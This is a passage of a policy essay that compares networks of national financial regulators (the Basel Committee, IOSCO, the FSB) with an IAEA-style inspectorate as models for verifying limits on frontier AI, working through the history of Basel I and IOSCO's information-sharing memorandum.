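# Networks of national regulators as an alternative to an international AI inspectorate

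## How regulatory networks work, and what an inspectorate would do instead

A regulatory network is a standing group of national regulators who deal with each other directly, without a treaty or a central enforcer. Bank supervisors and securities regulators have worked in such networks for decades. They agree on common standards in committee, implement them at home, and review one another's work. These standards are soft law, which means they don't bind a state until it adopts them into national law.

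Governments that want to limit the most capable AI systems could try the same method. Several governments already run AI safety institutes, which test advanced AI systems, and the institutes belong to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES). The main alternative is an international inspectorate, a body that states create and whose own staff may enter sites, check compliance and report breaches. Financial regulators have long worked through networks, and their record can help governments judge whether a network would work for AI. In *The Globalized Governance of Finance*, the legal scholar David Zaring asks whether other fields should copy finance's networks instead of making treaties and setting up tribunals.

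### Three networks in finance

The financial networks grew out of bank failures. On 26 June 1974 German regulators closed Herstatt, a mid-sized Cologne bank, at the end of the German business day. Herstatt had already received Deutschmarks for its currency trades but had not yet delivered the dollars it owed in New York, and foreign-exchange trading around the world stopped. In the same year depositors rushed to withdraw their money from Franklin National Bank on Long Island, whose Italian owner had drained its capital while US regulators could not see what he was doing with its assets. Zaring recounts that there was then no global regulator and there were no international rules for banks that worked across borders.

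The central-bank governors of the leading economies responded by setting up the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision. The Committee's *Organisation and governance* lists 45 members from 28 jurisdictions, including the US Federal Reserve and the People's Bank of China. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), an institution in Basel that serves central banks, provides the secretariat, most of whose professional staff are on loan from members. The Committee generally meets three times a year and decides by consensus. Under its *Charter*, its decisions "do not have legal force", but members undertake to put the standards into domestic law on time and to submit to reviews. Many countries outside the Committee also adopt its standards.

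The International Organization of Securities Commissions (IOSCO) brings together the regulators of stock and derivatives markets. Its members oversee more than 95% of the world's securities markets, in more than 130 jurisdictions, according to IOSCO's *Annual Report 2024*. It has a secretariat in Madrid and no founding treaty. A private bill of Quebec's National Assembly incorporated it (Slaughter 1997, *The Real New World Order*). IOSCO's by-laws are somewhat firmer than the Basel charter. Members can settle matters by majority vote, a national regulator applying for ordinary membership must first sign the organisation's information-sharing agreement, and the committee of members' presidents may impose sanctions on a member. IOSCO has no authority over the firms its members supervise.

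The Financial Stability Board (FSB) coordinates the work of the other financial networks. The leaders of the G20, a group of large economies, created it in April 2009 after the financial crisis, and its members include finance ministries as well as central banks and regulators. It covers 25 jurisdictions and 10 international bodies and has a secretariat of about 38 people. The secretariat cost 15.2 million Swiss francs in the year to March 2026, of which the BIS paid 14.9 million (FSB 2026). The FSB has been an association under Swiss law since 2013, but Article 23 of the *Charter of the Financial Stability Board* (2012) rules out any legal rights or obligations. Members do commit to implementing international standards and undergoing periodic peer reviews, in which officials of other members assess their rules or practice. Under the FSB's *Articles of Association* (2013), a member may withdraw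 from any activity or decision that does not fit its own legal or policy framework.

A regulator can also remain a member of a network without attending its meetings. Russia's central bank is still on the Basel Committee's list of members, but the Bank for International Settlements has suspended its access to meetings, and the Russian authorities have agreed not to attend meetings of the Financial Stability Board.

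### From the committee room to a bank's books

The history of one banking standard shows where the legal force comes from. Banks fund themselves partly with shareholders' money and partly with money they owe to others. When the shareholders' part is small, a slight fall in the value of a bank's assets is enough to make it insolvent. To guard against this, the Basel Committee agreed in 2010 on a leverage ratio. Under this standard, a bank's core capital, which is mostly shareholders' money, had to be at least 3% of its total exposures, meaning its loans, its securities and certain commitments that do not appear on its balance sheet. A bank with exposures of $1 trillion would need $30 billion of core capital.

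Under the charter, the Committee must put a draft standard out to public consultation, normally for 90 days. The members then adopt the text by consensus and, for major decisions, seek the endorsement of their own governors and heads of supervision. At this point no bank has a new legal duty. The Committee expects each member to bring the standard into local law through its ordinary rule-making by an agreed date. A member that cannot copy the text exactly should aim for the closest equivalent. In the United States, three federal agencies wrote the 3% minimum into binding regulations in 2013, to take effect in 2018. Zaring describes this as a two-step process in which binding obligations arise, if at all, only when regulators make domestic rules.

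National regulators then supervise the firm. A large American bank calculates its ratio every quarter and reports it. Examiners check the figures using statutory powers, meaning authority under legislation to demand documents, enter premises and impose conditions. US law requires an insured bank that falls below the minimum to file a plan for restoring its capital, and restricts the dividends it may pay in the meantime. Only national authorities can compel the bank to act. The Basel Committee becomes involved again only through the Regulatory Consistency Assessment Programme (RCAP), in which officials from other members compare the national rules with the agreed standard. According to Zaring, this peer review takes the place that a tribunal would have under a treaty.

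### The inspectorate model

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957 and based in Vienna, is the usual model for an inspectorate. It employs roughly 2,500 people. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them, and they sign agreements that open their nuclear industry to the agency.

A state first declares what nuclear material it has and where, then keeps accounts of the material and reports changes. Agency inspectors visit the sites, count and weigh what they find, take samples for laboratory analysis, and leave seals and cameras to monitor the material between visits. They are checking whether enough material for a bomb has gone missing. The agency puts that amount at 8 kilograms for plutonium. The inspectors report to the agency's Director General, who takes evidence of a breach to the 35-state Board of Governors.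 If the Board finds that a state has broken its agreement, it reports the state to the UN Security Council, which can order sanctions.

North Korea was an early test of this system. In 1992 the agency's samples contradicted the country's declaration of how much plutonium it had separated. The agency asked to inspect two further sites, North Korea refused, and in April 1993 the Board reported the country to the Security Council. In 2006 North Korea tested a nuclear weapon. Inspectors with a right of access had caught a false declaration that reading North Korea's regulations would not have revealed. But any penalty depended on other governments, and any of the five permanent members of the Security Council can veto one.

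The treaty recognises those same five states as nuclear powers and does not oblige them to accept inspections. An AI inspectorate could hardly start by exempting the leading powers, because the companies that train the most capable systems are concentrated there.

Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and found that the idea of an IAEA-like body is prominent in the debate. The review also lists the usual objections to copying the IAEA for AI: AI has uses across the whole economy, companies and other non-state actors do much of the research, and digital technology is hard to detect. Some of the works discuss the Baruch Plan of 1946, under which an international organisation would have controlled the raw materials and had a monopoly on all dangerous nuclear activities. The Soviet Union rejected the plan,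 according to one work Hatz cites, because it looked like an attempt to make American dominance permanent. An inspectorate would be more moderate than the Baruch Plan, because states and firms would keep running their own facilities and outsiders would only check them.

### What there would be to check

A frontier AI limit is a binding rule on the most capable AI systems. It could cap training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train one model. Suppose the cap is 10^27 operations and each chip performs 10^15 operations a second. Then 100,000 chips working together would reach the cap in 10^7 seconds, or about 116 days. Whoever checks compliance has to know how many chips ran, for how long, and whether they were all training the same model.

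A government could instead require a test before release, for example of whether a model gives a novice real help with building a biological weapon. The checker would then need access to the model and some assurance that the company releases the version it handed over. A third option is a waiting period, which would require a developer whose model passes some threshold of capability to pause before training further. This may be the hardest of the three to verify, because the breach would happen inside the company's own data centres and might not result in a product.

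For any of these limits, as for any banking rule, "is the country complying?" covers several different questions:

- Are the national rules right on paper?
- Does the national regulator apply them?
- Does the firm in fact comply?

An outsider can check whether the American leverage ratio rule matches the Basel standard by comparing the two texts. To judge whether the regulator applies the rule, the outsider needs to know how often examiners visit and what they do about a shortfall. Whether a bank complies depends on its true exposures, which may differ from those it reported. Basel Committee members commit themselves to reviews of their "domestic rules and supervisory practices", which cover the rules and their application. Checking that firms comply is mainly a matter for the home authority, the regulator of the country where the firm is based, and the other members largely rely on its findings.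 An IAEA inspector starts by checking the material in the plant against the declaration, and even a flawless national statute does not excuse a mismatch.

### The dispute over networks

Anne-Marie Slaughter, an American scholar of international law, made the best-known case for networks in a 1997 essay. She argued that a centrally run world order was infeasible because the major powers would not cede authority to it, and that networks were the "fast, flexible, and effective" alternative. Regulators can agree a memorandum without waiting for diplomats or legislatures. The officials who negotiate a standard are specialists, they implement it themselves, and they stay answerable to their own citizens. Slaughter also held that such agreements are self-enforcing, because each country can enforce its own law better if the others carry out the agreement too. For example, a securities regulator who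 helps a foreign colleague trace a fraudster will later want the same help in return.

Slaughter (2004) argued in *A New World Order* that networks could create "a genuine global rule of law without centralized global institutions". By Slaughter's account, the legal scholar Kal Raustiala made the more modest claim that networks bring national rules closer together, which often makes deeper cooperation possible through formal agreements. On that view, a network complements treaties, and one for AI might make it easier to agree on an inspectorate later.

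Pierre-Hugues Verdier (2009), in *Transnational Regulatory Networks and Their Limits*, replied that the features Slaughter admired also limit networks. Networks are decentralized, so each regulator answers to its own legislature and industry and will bargain for domestic interests over the best global rule. They are specialized, so a bank supervisor cannot offer a concession on farm tariffs in return for a stricter capital rule. Without such trades, members who disagree over who should bear the cost tend to weaken the standard or accept what the most powerful states want. Networks are also informal, so they cannot monitor or punish a member that later relaxes the rule under pressure from its own banks.

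According to Verdier's summary of the article for Opinio Juris, an international law blog, networks did well at coordinating fraud enforcement among developed markets and reducing delays in international merger reviews, where everyone stood to gain. They had much more trouble with offshore financial centres, which attract business with lax or secretive rules, and in those cases powerful countries resorted to coercion.

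*Coordination and Conflict* (Ahdieh 2015) shows how much of this disagreement rests on game theory. Two regulators can each keep a strict rule or relax it. In an assurance game, neither has a reason to relax as long as the other keeps the rule, whereas in a prisoner's dilemma, a regulator does better by relaxing alone. The assurance payoffs below are Ahdieh's, from the standard example of two hunters who can catch a stag only together. Changing one number from 1 to 5 turns the game into a prisoner's dilemma.

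| What the two regulators do | Payoff to regulator A, assurance game | Payoff to regulator A, prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| Both keep the strict rule | 4 | 4 |
| A relaxes, B keeps it | 1 | 5 |
| Both relax | 1 | 1 |
| A keeps it, B relaxes | −1 | −1 |

In the assurance game, A worries only that B might relax, and a network can ease that worry through regular meetings, shared information and growing trust. This is the situation in which Slaughter's agreements enforce themselves. In the prisoner's dilemma, A does better by relaxing no matter what B does, so trusting B gives A no reason to hold back. Someone has to be able to detect the breach and penalise it. Verdier's doubts are strongest here. Ahdieh accepts that formal institutions may be crucial in some conflicts, but objects to dismissing networks whenever interests diverge. Countries that want different standards may still prefer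 a common one to none, and a network can help them agree on it.

Zaring answered Verdier on other grounds in *Response to Transnational Regulatory Networks and Their Limits* (Opinio Juris, 2009). He argued that states also breach treaties and that major institutions such as the United Nations are often inactive, so networks should be judged against those alternatives rather than against perfect compliance. He nonetheless conceded that the Basel Committee and similar bodies had produced almost no international response to the financial crisis then under way, and he gave networks only qualified support. Slaughter had already conceded in *A New World Order* that, for some problems, only powerful supranational institutions could overcome the obstacles to collective action.

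Whether a frontier AI limit is a problem of that kind depends partly on its design. Two governments that both fear a dangerous release gain from a common test, and each has reason to run it properly if the other does. A cap on training compute would most constrain the country whose companies are closest to it, so the governments would argue over where to set it, and officials who only test AI systems can't offer concessions in other policy areas to settle the dispute. Under a waiting period, a government that secretly let its developers continue while foreign rivals paused might gain a lead worth far more to it than the goodwill of its fellow regulators, and it would be most tempted to do this where it expected to go undetected.

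## Basel I, 1988: agreement under pressure from the largest markets

Until 1988 each country decided how much capital its banks needed, and a government that required little gave its banks a price advantage abroad. Ethan Kapstein (1989), in *Resolving the regulator's dilemma*, gives the example of two banks with $100 in assets each. One has $5 of capital and the other $2.50, and the shareholders of both want a return of 50%. The first bank must therefore earn $2.50 on its assets, while the second needs only $1.25 and can charge borrowers less. A regulator who raised the requirement alone would make the country's banks safer but lose them business. That looks like a prisoner's dilemma, the kind of problem that should be hardest for a network of regulators to solve. Yet in July 1988 the bank supervisors of twelve countries agreed on a common minimum, now called Basel I, and more than a hundred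 countries later adopted it.

### The debt crisis and the bilateral deal

In August 1982 Mexico announced that it could no longer service its foreign debt, and other Latin American governments soon did the same. The nine largest American commercial banks had lent Mexico, Argentina and Brazil the equivalent of 140% of the banks' capital, according to the political scientist Thomas Oatley in *The Dilemmas of International Financial Regulation*. If those loans had become worthless, the banks would have been insolvent. The US government wanted the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to states in financial trouble, to give the debtors new credit so they could keep paying. The IMF needed 47% more money to do this, including $8.4 billion from the United States. Congress approved the US contribution but insisted on stricter bank regulation in return.

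The International Lending Supervision Act of 1983 wrote this bargain into law. It gave federal regulators the power to set minimum capital levels and to order a bank below the minimum to make up the shortfall. It also instructed the Federal Reserve and the Treasury to encourage other major banking countries to strengthen their own banks' capital. American bankers argued that they were already losing business because of lenient rules abroad, above all to Japanese banks. By Oatley's account, Congress responded by linking higher requirements at home to an international agreement.

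The Basel Committee had been studying bank capital for several years, but its members were reluctant to commit. Kentaro Tamura's doctoral thesis on Japan and the accord, *Preference Formation, Negotiations and Implementation* (2005), describes what happened next. In January 1986 the three US federal bank regulators proposed a domestic rule that would tie a bank's capital to the riskiness of its assets. The banks protested that this would put them at a disadvantage against foreign banks and American financial firms that were not banks. The regulators concluded that they could get the rule through at home only if other countries took similar measures. They approached the Bank of England rather than wait for the Committee.

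The Bank of England had its own reasons to agree. British banks also faced thinly capitalised Japanese rivals, and the Bank wanted to counter an emerging European Community standard that it opposed. Brian Quinn of the Bank of England and William Taylor of the Federal Reserve began talks in the autumn of 1986. Their main difficulty was deciding what counted as capital. They disagreed over certain convertible bonds, which only the Americans accepted, and some preferred shares, which only the British accepted. They agreed to let banks count the disputed instruments only up to a limit.

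The Bank of England and the Federal Reserve issued the *Agreed proposal of the United States Federal Banking Supervisory Authorities* (1987) for consultation on 8 January 1987. Under the proposal, a bank would sort its assets into five classes with weights from 0% to 100%, add an allowance for commitments not on its balance sheet, and divide its capital by the weighted total. In a press release, the three American regulators, the OCC, FDIC and Federal Reserve (1987), said they would set the minimum ratio later. Britain and the United States hoped that other countries would follow.

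American bankers were dissatisfied with the deal. Ira Stepanian, president of the Bank of Boston, complained that it left out Japan, home to seven of the world's ten largest banks. Lichtenstein (1988) reports in *Introductory Note to the Basle Committee Paper on Proposals for International Convergence* that the US agencies then deferred final action until more countries joined. Although the United States had the strongest position in world finance, its regulators had announced a rule they were not ready to impose on their own banks unless Japan and the rest of Western Europe did the same.

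### How Japan joined

In the mid-1980s Japanese banks made more than a third of all international loans. A month before the announcement, Gerald Corrigan, president of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, told three officials of Japan's Ministry of Finance over dinner that a deal with the British was close, and sounded them out about joining. Japanese bankers suspected that the real purpose was to slow their growth. Many Japanese banks had bought shares in other companies long before, still carried them in their accounts at the original price, and could sell them at a large profit to cover loan losses. The proposal did not count these unrealised gains as capital, because the American and British regulators thought share prices too volatile.

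According to Tamura, the Japanese banks nevertheless felt they could not reject the proposal. They saw a real threat of exclusion from New York and London, which would have been a disaster for their international business, so they concentrated on getting better terms. When the Basel Committee took up the proposal in April 1987, the Japanese delegates were isolated. They withheld full commitment until the others agreed to take the unrealised gains into account.

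In early June Taylor led an American delegation to Japan, where the ministry's officials showed what the US–UK formula implied for large banks in the three countries. The Japanese banks had by far the lowest capital ratios and the British the highest. Yet Moody's gave nine of the Japanese banks its top grade and rated most of the big American banks well below that. The Americans dropped their outright opposition to counting unrealised gains, because the formula contradicted the market's judgement and Japan was too large to leave out. On 13 September, in London, the three countries agreed that banks could count 45% of their unrealised gains as capital, compared with the 70% Japan had asked for. The lower figure took account of the tax, between 50% and 60%, that a Japanese bank would pay if it sold the shares.

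The twelve countries published a joint proposal in December 1987 and adopted the final text the following July. They settled on a minimum ratio of 8% only near the end. Peter Cooke, who then chaired the Committee, said they had set it "by the seat of the pants". The figure roughly matched what the better-capitalised banks already held.

### The 8% rule on a small balance sheet

The Basel I accord, published by the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision as *International Convergence of Capital Measurement and Capital Standards* (1988), requires banks to hold capital equal to 8% of their risk-weighted assets, a total in which riskier assets count for more. At least half of this capital must be core capital, or tier 1, which consists of shareholders' equity and published reserves. The rest may be tier 2, which includes certain long-term debts and unrealised gains on shares. Banks had to reach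 7.25% by the end of 1990 and comply fully by the end of 1992.

Suppose a bank has assets of $1 billion and has promised a company a two-year credit line of $60 million, which the company has not yet used. The accord counts half of such a promise as a loan.

| What the bank holds | Amount ($ million) | Risk weight | Risk-weighted amount ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash and US government bonds | 200 | 0% | 0 |
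| Loans to banks in rich countries | 100 | 20% | 20 |
| Home mortgages | 300 | 50% | 150 |
| Company loans, and shares at their purchase price | 400 | 100% | 400 |
| Unused credit line of 60, counted at half | 30 | 100% | 30 |
| Total | | | 600 |

The bank needs capital of $48 million, which is 8% of $600 million, and at least $24 million of this must be core capital. If it moves $100 million from company loans into government bonds, it needs $8 million less. If it moves the same sum from a top-rated company to a heavily indebted start-up, the requirement stays the same, although default is much more likely.

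Oatley argues that the accord encouraged banks to choose the riskier, better-paying loans within each risk class. Banks could also bundle their soundest loans into securities and move them off the balance sheet, leaving the weaker loans behind. Oatley cites a Federal Reserve estimate that securities used to reduce capital requirements in this way amounted to more than 25% of the total assets of the ten largest American banks. A bank could thus become more likely to fail while still complying with the accord. The accord dealt mainly with credit risk, the danger that borrowers do not repay. According to the BIS's *History of the Basel Committee*, an amendment in January 1996 extended it to other risks.

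The same balance sheet shows the effect of Japan's concession. Suppose the bank is Japanese and holds shares that cost $20 million and are now worth $60 million. It can count 45% of the $40 million gain, or $18 million, as tier 2 capital. With $30 million of core capital, it has exactly the $48 million it needs. If share prices then halve, the gain shrinks to $10 million, only $4.5 million of it counts, and the bank's capital ratio drops from 8% to 5.75%, even though all its borrowers are still paying. To get back to 8%, the bank must raise $13.5 million of new capital or cut its risk-weighted assets by about $169 million.

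Japan's banks faced this problem after 1990. The Nikkei index of Tokyo share prices was almost 39,000 at the end of 1989 but around 19,000 for much of the early 1990s. In July 1991 the investment bank Salomon Brothers estimated that eleven large Japanese banks would have an average capital ratio of 8.39% with the Nikkei at 24,500, but only 7.40% with it at 18,500.

Japanese regulators resisted the banks' calls to relax the standard, and in 1992 they put a capital requirement into the Banking Law for the first time. Tamura nonetheless describes Japan's compliance as ineffectual. The authorities were lenient about bad loans, and in 1998 politicians intervened to change the accounting rules. If a bank doesn't write off a loan that will never be repaid, it overstates its capital and can report a ratio above 8% when the true ratio is lower. Japan's law contained the right rule, so a reviewer who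 only compared it with the accord would have missed the failure. The Committee had said it would monitor and review how members applied the accord, but it had no right to inspect a bank's loan files.

### Why the other countries followed

One explanation starts from the dominant market, a national market so large that foreign firms accept its rules to keep access. Beth Simmons (2001), in *The International Politics of Harmonization*, takes a new American rule as given and asks whether the United States suffers if other countries keep different rules, and whether those countries gain by copying the American one. These two yes-or-no questions give four possible outcomes.

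| | Others gain by copying the rule | Others gain by keeping different rules |
|---|---|---|
| Divergence harms the dominant market | Market pressure brings countries into line, and an international body gives technical help. Example: bank capital | The dominant country applies political pressure, often through a body that monitors and penalises. Example: money laundering |
| Divergence does it little harm | Countries converge on their own. Example: accounting standards for firms listing shares | Convergence is unlikely |

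Simmons argues that foreign banks with too little capital could harm American ones because banks lend heavily to each other. Between 1983 and 1997, claims on other banks averaged about 58% of bank assets in countries that report to the Bank for International Settlements. Other countries also had a reason to copy the rule, because a bank not subject to it looked less safe to the firms it dealt with. The head of Australia's central bank warned in 1995 that such banks risked seeming "somewhat inferior" to their competitors.

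The spread of the accord beyond the Committee is the best evidence for this view. In a BIS survey that Simmons reports, all 129 countries had some form of capital requirement by 1994, and 92% used a risk-weighted method like Basel's. Bryce Quillin points out that the standard spread without an enforcement mechanism or a systematic political campaign. A regulatory network can therefore get a rule widely adopted without the power to punish, as long as firms profit from being seen to follow it. That condition is harder to meet for a limit on frontier AI. Holding more capital makes a bank a safer partner for other firms, but pausing training gives a developer's customers no such benefit.

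Simmons's theory fits the conduct of the United States less well. It assumes that the dominant regulator will go ahead whatever others do, but American regulators deferred action in 1987. The political scientist David Singer explains their hesitation better in *Regulating Capital* (2007). He argues that regulators have to satisfy both legislators, who may intervene after a financial crisis, and an industry that fears foreign competition. When no domestic rule can satisfy both, regulators seek an international standard that imposes similar costs on foreign firms. This explains why the initiative came from Washington and why it followed a debt crisis that had angered Congress.

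Oatley and Nabors (1998), in *Redistributive Cooperation*, also begin with domestic politics, but they see the accord as a deliberate transfer of costs to Japanese banks. They argue that American politicians wanted tougher regulation without leaving their own banks to bear the whole cost. Agreement came only after the United States had used its market power to remove the status quo as an option, so that Japanese banks could no longer count on keeping both their low capital and their access to New York. The accord's stated aims leave room for this reading, since one was to reduce "an existing source of competitive inequality among international banks". Zaring (2014), in *A Paradigm of Global Financial Regulation*, notes that officials have often justified common capital standards as a "level playing field".

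Tamura disputes this account from the Japanese side. Japan's Ministry of Finance already worried that its banks held too little capital and managed risk badly, and the banks were not complying with its domestic rules, so foreign pressure was useful to it. Its officials leaked selected information about the talks, warned bankers that the terms might be very severe, and urged them to raise capital. The banks raised about 10 trillion yen by issuing shares between 1987 and 1989. They did not expect the accord to hurt them much, because they thought rising share prices would easily lift their capital above the 8% minimum. Their later trouble came largely from the fall in those prices, a danger that American and British negotiators had pointed out in 1987. On this evidence, Oatley and Nabors are persuasive about why Japan's banks agreed to negotiate but less persuasive about what the ministry wanted.

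Daniel Drezner, another political scientist, argues in *All Politics Is Global* (2007) that international standards take effect when the great powers, which he defines by the size of their internal markets, agree on them. This helps explain why Japan got its 45% concession on share gains. Japan could bargain because a standard that left out its banks would have been of little use to their American competitors, whereas most countries that later adopted the accord had no part in writing it. The concession determined how exposed Japan's banks were when the stock market fell, so it mattered more than Simmons suggests when she describes negotiations after the dominant country's first move as "merely splitting hairs".

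Kapstein's article gives more weight to shared risk and shared understanding. Officials in all the main banking centres worried about how entangled large banks had become, and years of meetings in Basel had given them common ways of measuring the danger. In the early 1980s the Committee had developed the idea of separate tiers to compare capital across countries, and several of its members used risk weights before the United States did. This earlier work explains the accord's design and how quickly the Committee could finish it once serious talks began. Kapstein's emphasis on shared risk also fits the Japanese ministry's worries about its own banks. But the same officials, with much the same knowledge, had made little progress before the bilateral deal. Kapstein himself attributes the agreement to a combination of market factors, common knowledge and leadership by powerful states, which allows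 for the pressure that the other accounts stress.

Verdier (2013), in *The Political Economy of International Financial Regulation*, calls the 1988 accord a major exception to regulatory networks' poor record of durably raising standards of this kind, and adds that the accord weakened substantially over time.

### The US law of 1991

The accord set a capital ratio for banks, but the regulator of a country where a foreign bank operated, known as the host authority, still had no assurance that the home authority was supervising the bank properly. In July 1991 regulators in several countries closed the Bank of Credit and Commerce International (BCCI), which had concealed fraud and heavy losses for years. Its main companies were in Luxembourg and the Cayman Islands, and it ran much of its business from London, so no single authority was responsible for the whole group. It had also secretly gained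 control of a large bank in Washington.

Congress responded in December 1991 with the Foreign Bank Supervision Enhancement Act, which required foreign banks to get the Federal Reserve's approval before opening a branch in the United States. The Federal Reserve could generally approve only if the home authority supervised the bank comprehensively and on a consolidated basis, meaning across all its operations worldwide. The bank also had to provide enough information for the Federal Reserve to judge this. If home supervision proved inadequate, the Federal Reserve could close an existing branch.

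The Act also called for a study of foreign capital rules. The Federal Reserve and Treasury Department compared those rules with the accord in their *Capital Equivalency Report* (1992), which they sent to the banking committees of both houses of Congress.

The Act let American officials ask for evidence and refuse a foreign bank entry if the evidence was not good enough, but it did not let them inspect a foreign regulator as the IAEA inspects a nuclear plant. Any country can pass such a law, but the pressure it creates depends on how much foreign banks would lose by staying out of that country's market. Few countries could cost an American bank as much as the United States could cost a foreign one.

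## The IOSCO information-sharing agreement: legal powers as the price of entry

The American law of 1991 worked because a foreign bank had to ask permission before it opened a branch, but someone who commits securities fraud from abroad doesn't need a regulator's permission. Suppose a company listed in Toronto is about to receive a takeover bid, and the day before the announcement somebody buys a large block of its shares through a broker in Singapore. The Ontario regulator can see the trade and the name of the broker, but not the client. The broker's records are in Singapore, and an Ontario official has no power to demand them. They may show only that the client is a company registered in Guernsey, and the profit may already be in a bank in a fourth country.

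Pairs of regulators had long signed agreements to help each other in such cases, but linking every pair among 131 regulators would take 8,515 agreements. In May 2002 IOSCO offered its members a single agreement, the *Multilateral Memorandum of Understanding Concerning Consultation and Cooperation* (2002). Its preamble cites the attacks of September 11, 2001 as a reason for closer cooperation. The memorandum creates no legal obligations, but a regulator may sign only after other members have examined its country's statutes and found that it has the necessary powers.

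### What a signatory must be able to do

A signatory must be able to obtain the following for a foreign colleague, either directly or through another public body in its country:

- records from which an investigator can reconstruct any trade in securities or derivatives, including the money that moved through the related bank and brokerage accounts
- the account holder, amount, time and price of each trade, and the person and firm that handled it
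- the identity of the people who own or control companies registered in the country
- statements from people who may know something about the case

The regulator also needs legal authority to send this material abroad, and bank secrecy laws must not prevent it. The foreign regulator must be free to use the evidence in its own enforcement proceedings and to support a criminal prosecution. A signatory has to help even when the conduct would be legal in its own country and it has no interest of its own in the case. In the Toronto example, Guernsey's regulator could not refuse to name the company's owner on the grounds that no Guernsey investor had lost money.

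These powers are of little use if firms keep no records, so applicants must show that their law requires firms to keep them. IOSCO's *Frequently Asked Questions*, a guide for applicants, gives five years as the norm. The guide also includes a question about the penalties the regulator can use against a person who refuses to hand over information.

Signatories do not have to agree on what counts as fraud. Zaring's chapter *Securities Regulation* (2019) points out that the memorandum helps each country enforce its own standards with evidence from abroad. Letting standards differ avoided the sort of dispute that had delayed Basel I, where every detail of the common rule favoured some countries' banks over others.

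### How IOSCO examines an applicant

An applicant answers nine questions about its powers and attaches the laws and regulations that support each answer. The secretariat checks that the file is complete and passes it to one of seven verification teams, made up of enforcement specialists from other members. The team may send the applicant several rounds of questions, and it lets the applicant comment on its draft report.

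The report then goes to the Screening Group, which consists of all seven teams and meets three times a year. Before recommending rejection, the group must tell the applicant in writing which provisions the applicant cannot meet and offer it a hearing. The final decision rests with the chairs of IOSCO's Board, its emerging-markets committee and the group that monitors the memorandum. An applicant that disagrees can ask the full Board to review the case. The process usually takes several months.

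A successful applicant is invited to sign. One that falls short receives a list of the gaps in its legal powers, and can join a separate list, Appendix B, by committing to seek the missing powers. IOSCO lets each country decide how to close its gaps. A single model statute would have been hard to write, because the members come from both civil-law and common-law traditions, as Egli Costi (2015) notes in *Institutional Evolution and Characteristics of the International Organization of Securities Commissions (IOSCO)*. The Screening Group will also assess a draft law on request.

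IOSCO's reviewers found gaps in the powers of South Korea's and Uruguay's regulators and placed them on Appendix B. According to an IOSCO announcement carried by DerivSource, later assessments found that both countries had made the necessary legal changes, and IOSCO accepted the regulators as full signatories.

IOSCO's procedures limit the reviewers to verifying the applicant's legal authority, so a regulator with excellent statutes but hardly any investigators could pass. The guide also warns applicants that the reviewers are not experts in their legislation, which means much depends on how well the applicant explains it.

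### Pressure on members that had not qualified

IOSCO cannot order a parliament to pass a law, and at first it relied on encouragement. Only eight regulators signed in the first year, according to Mondo Visione's *The IOSCO MMoU 20 Years of Facilitating Cross Border Enforcement Cooperation* (2022). In 2005 IOSCO's members made signing a condition of joining and gave existing members until January 2010 to sign or formally commit to seeking the legal powers they needed to do so.

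By 2010 the agreement had 65 signatories. In a resolution that year, IOSCO asked the regulators on Appendix B, which had so far only committed to qualifying, to apply for full status by January 2013. It also announced a public watch list of members that had not applied at all and promised more technical help for members struggling to qualify.

In February 2013 IOSCO named every member that had not signed the agreement. Its statement, which Finextra carried under the headline *Iosco names and shames non-signatories to MMoU on the exchange of information*, listed 93 signatories and 30 non-signatories, 25 of them on Appendix B. IOSCO aimed the list partly at governments and parliaments, since a securities regulator cannot rewrite its country's bank secrecy law. A regulator that wanted wider powers could now show its minister what the law lacked and point to the public embarrassment. Japan's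 finance ministry had used foreign pressure on its banks in much the same way in the 1980s.

That September, the members adopted a resolution penalizing regulators that had not signed (IOSCO, 2013). Those regulators could no longer nominate candidates for leadership posts, and any already in such posts would be asked to step down from March 2014. Non-signatories would lose their places on policy committees in June 2014 and their votes in September 2014.

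The resolution also urged members to consider precautions when authorising or supervising firms linked to non-signatory countries. Investment Executive reported that Hong Kong's regulator already had such a measure for overseas companies seeking a listing. This kind of measure could hurt a country whose companies want to raise money abroad far more than losing its vote in IOSCO would.

At the end of 2024 only seven ordinary members had not signed, and six were on Appendix B. The number of signatories grew fastest between 2010 and February 2013, from 65 to 93, before any of the penalties applied. Deadlines and the prospect of publicity seem to have been enough for many regulators, although IOSCO's technical help probably contributed too. Progress was slower among the 28 members that had still not signed in September 2013, which were presumably the harder cases.

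*What Makes Networks Effective* (Zaring 2009) distinguishes networks that use peer review to encourage members from those that use it as accreditation and put outsiders at a disadvantage. Zaring expected networks that offer benefits and also disadvantage outsiders to be the most successful, but at the time placed IOSCO among those that only encourage members. With its 2013 penalties, IOSCO moved much closer to accreditation, at least for this agreement.

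### The enhanced version of 2016

By the 2010s investigators often needed evidence that the original text did not mention, such as telephone records. IOSCO's *Enhanced Multilateral Memorandum of Understanding Concerning Consultation and Cooperation* (2016) added powers for regulators willing to go beyond that text.

| Kind of evidence or help | 2002 memorandum | 2016 memorandum |
|---|---|---|
| Trading records | Completed transactions | All orders, including those never carried out |
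| Statements | The regulator must at least be able to take voluntary statements | The regulator must be able to compel a person to attend |
| Auditors' working papers | Not listed | Required |
| Freezing of assets | Not listed | Required where the law permits; otherwise the regulator helps the foreign authority use other legal means |
| Telephone and internet subscriber records, and recordings held by regulated firms | Not listed | Required for the upper tier of signatories |

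A regulator that lacks only the powers in the last row can sign at a lower tier and move up later. The new text also requires a signatory to acknowledge a request within seven working days and gives it another seven to report on progress when the foreign regulator asks.

Members have been slow to apply to join the agreement. IOSCO began accepting applications in April 2017 and had received them from 32 jurisdictions by the end of 2024. Its annual report for that year mentions a working group set up to find out why eligible members were not applying as fast as expected. In 2025, IOSCO announced Kenya, Malaysia and Spain as new signatories.

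The new powers are more intrusive, and parliaments may hesitate to let a securities regulator obtain telephone records for a foreign government. The incentive to sign is also weaker. IOSCO expects all signatories to move to the enhanced version eventually, but a regulator can still join the organisation by signing the 2002 text alone. This suggests that the earlier memorandum spread so widely in good part because of the penalties IOSCO attached to not signing it.

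### Why regulators use it

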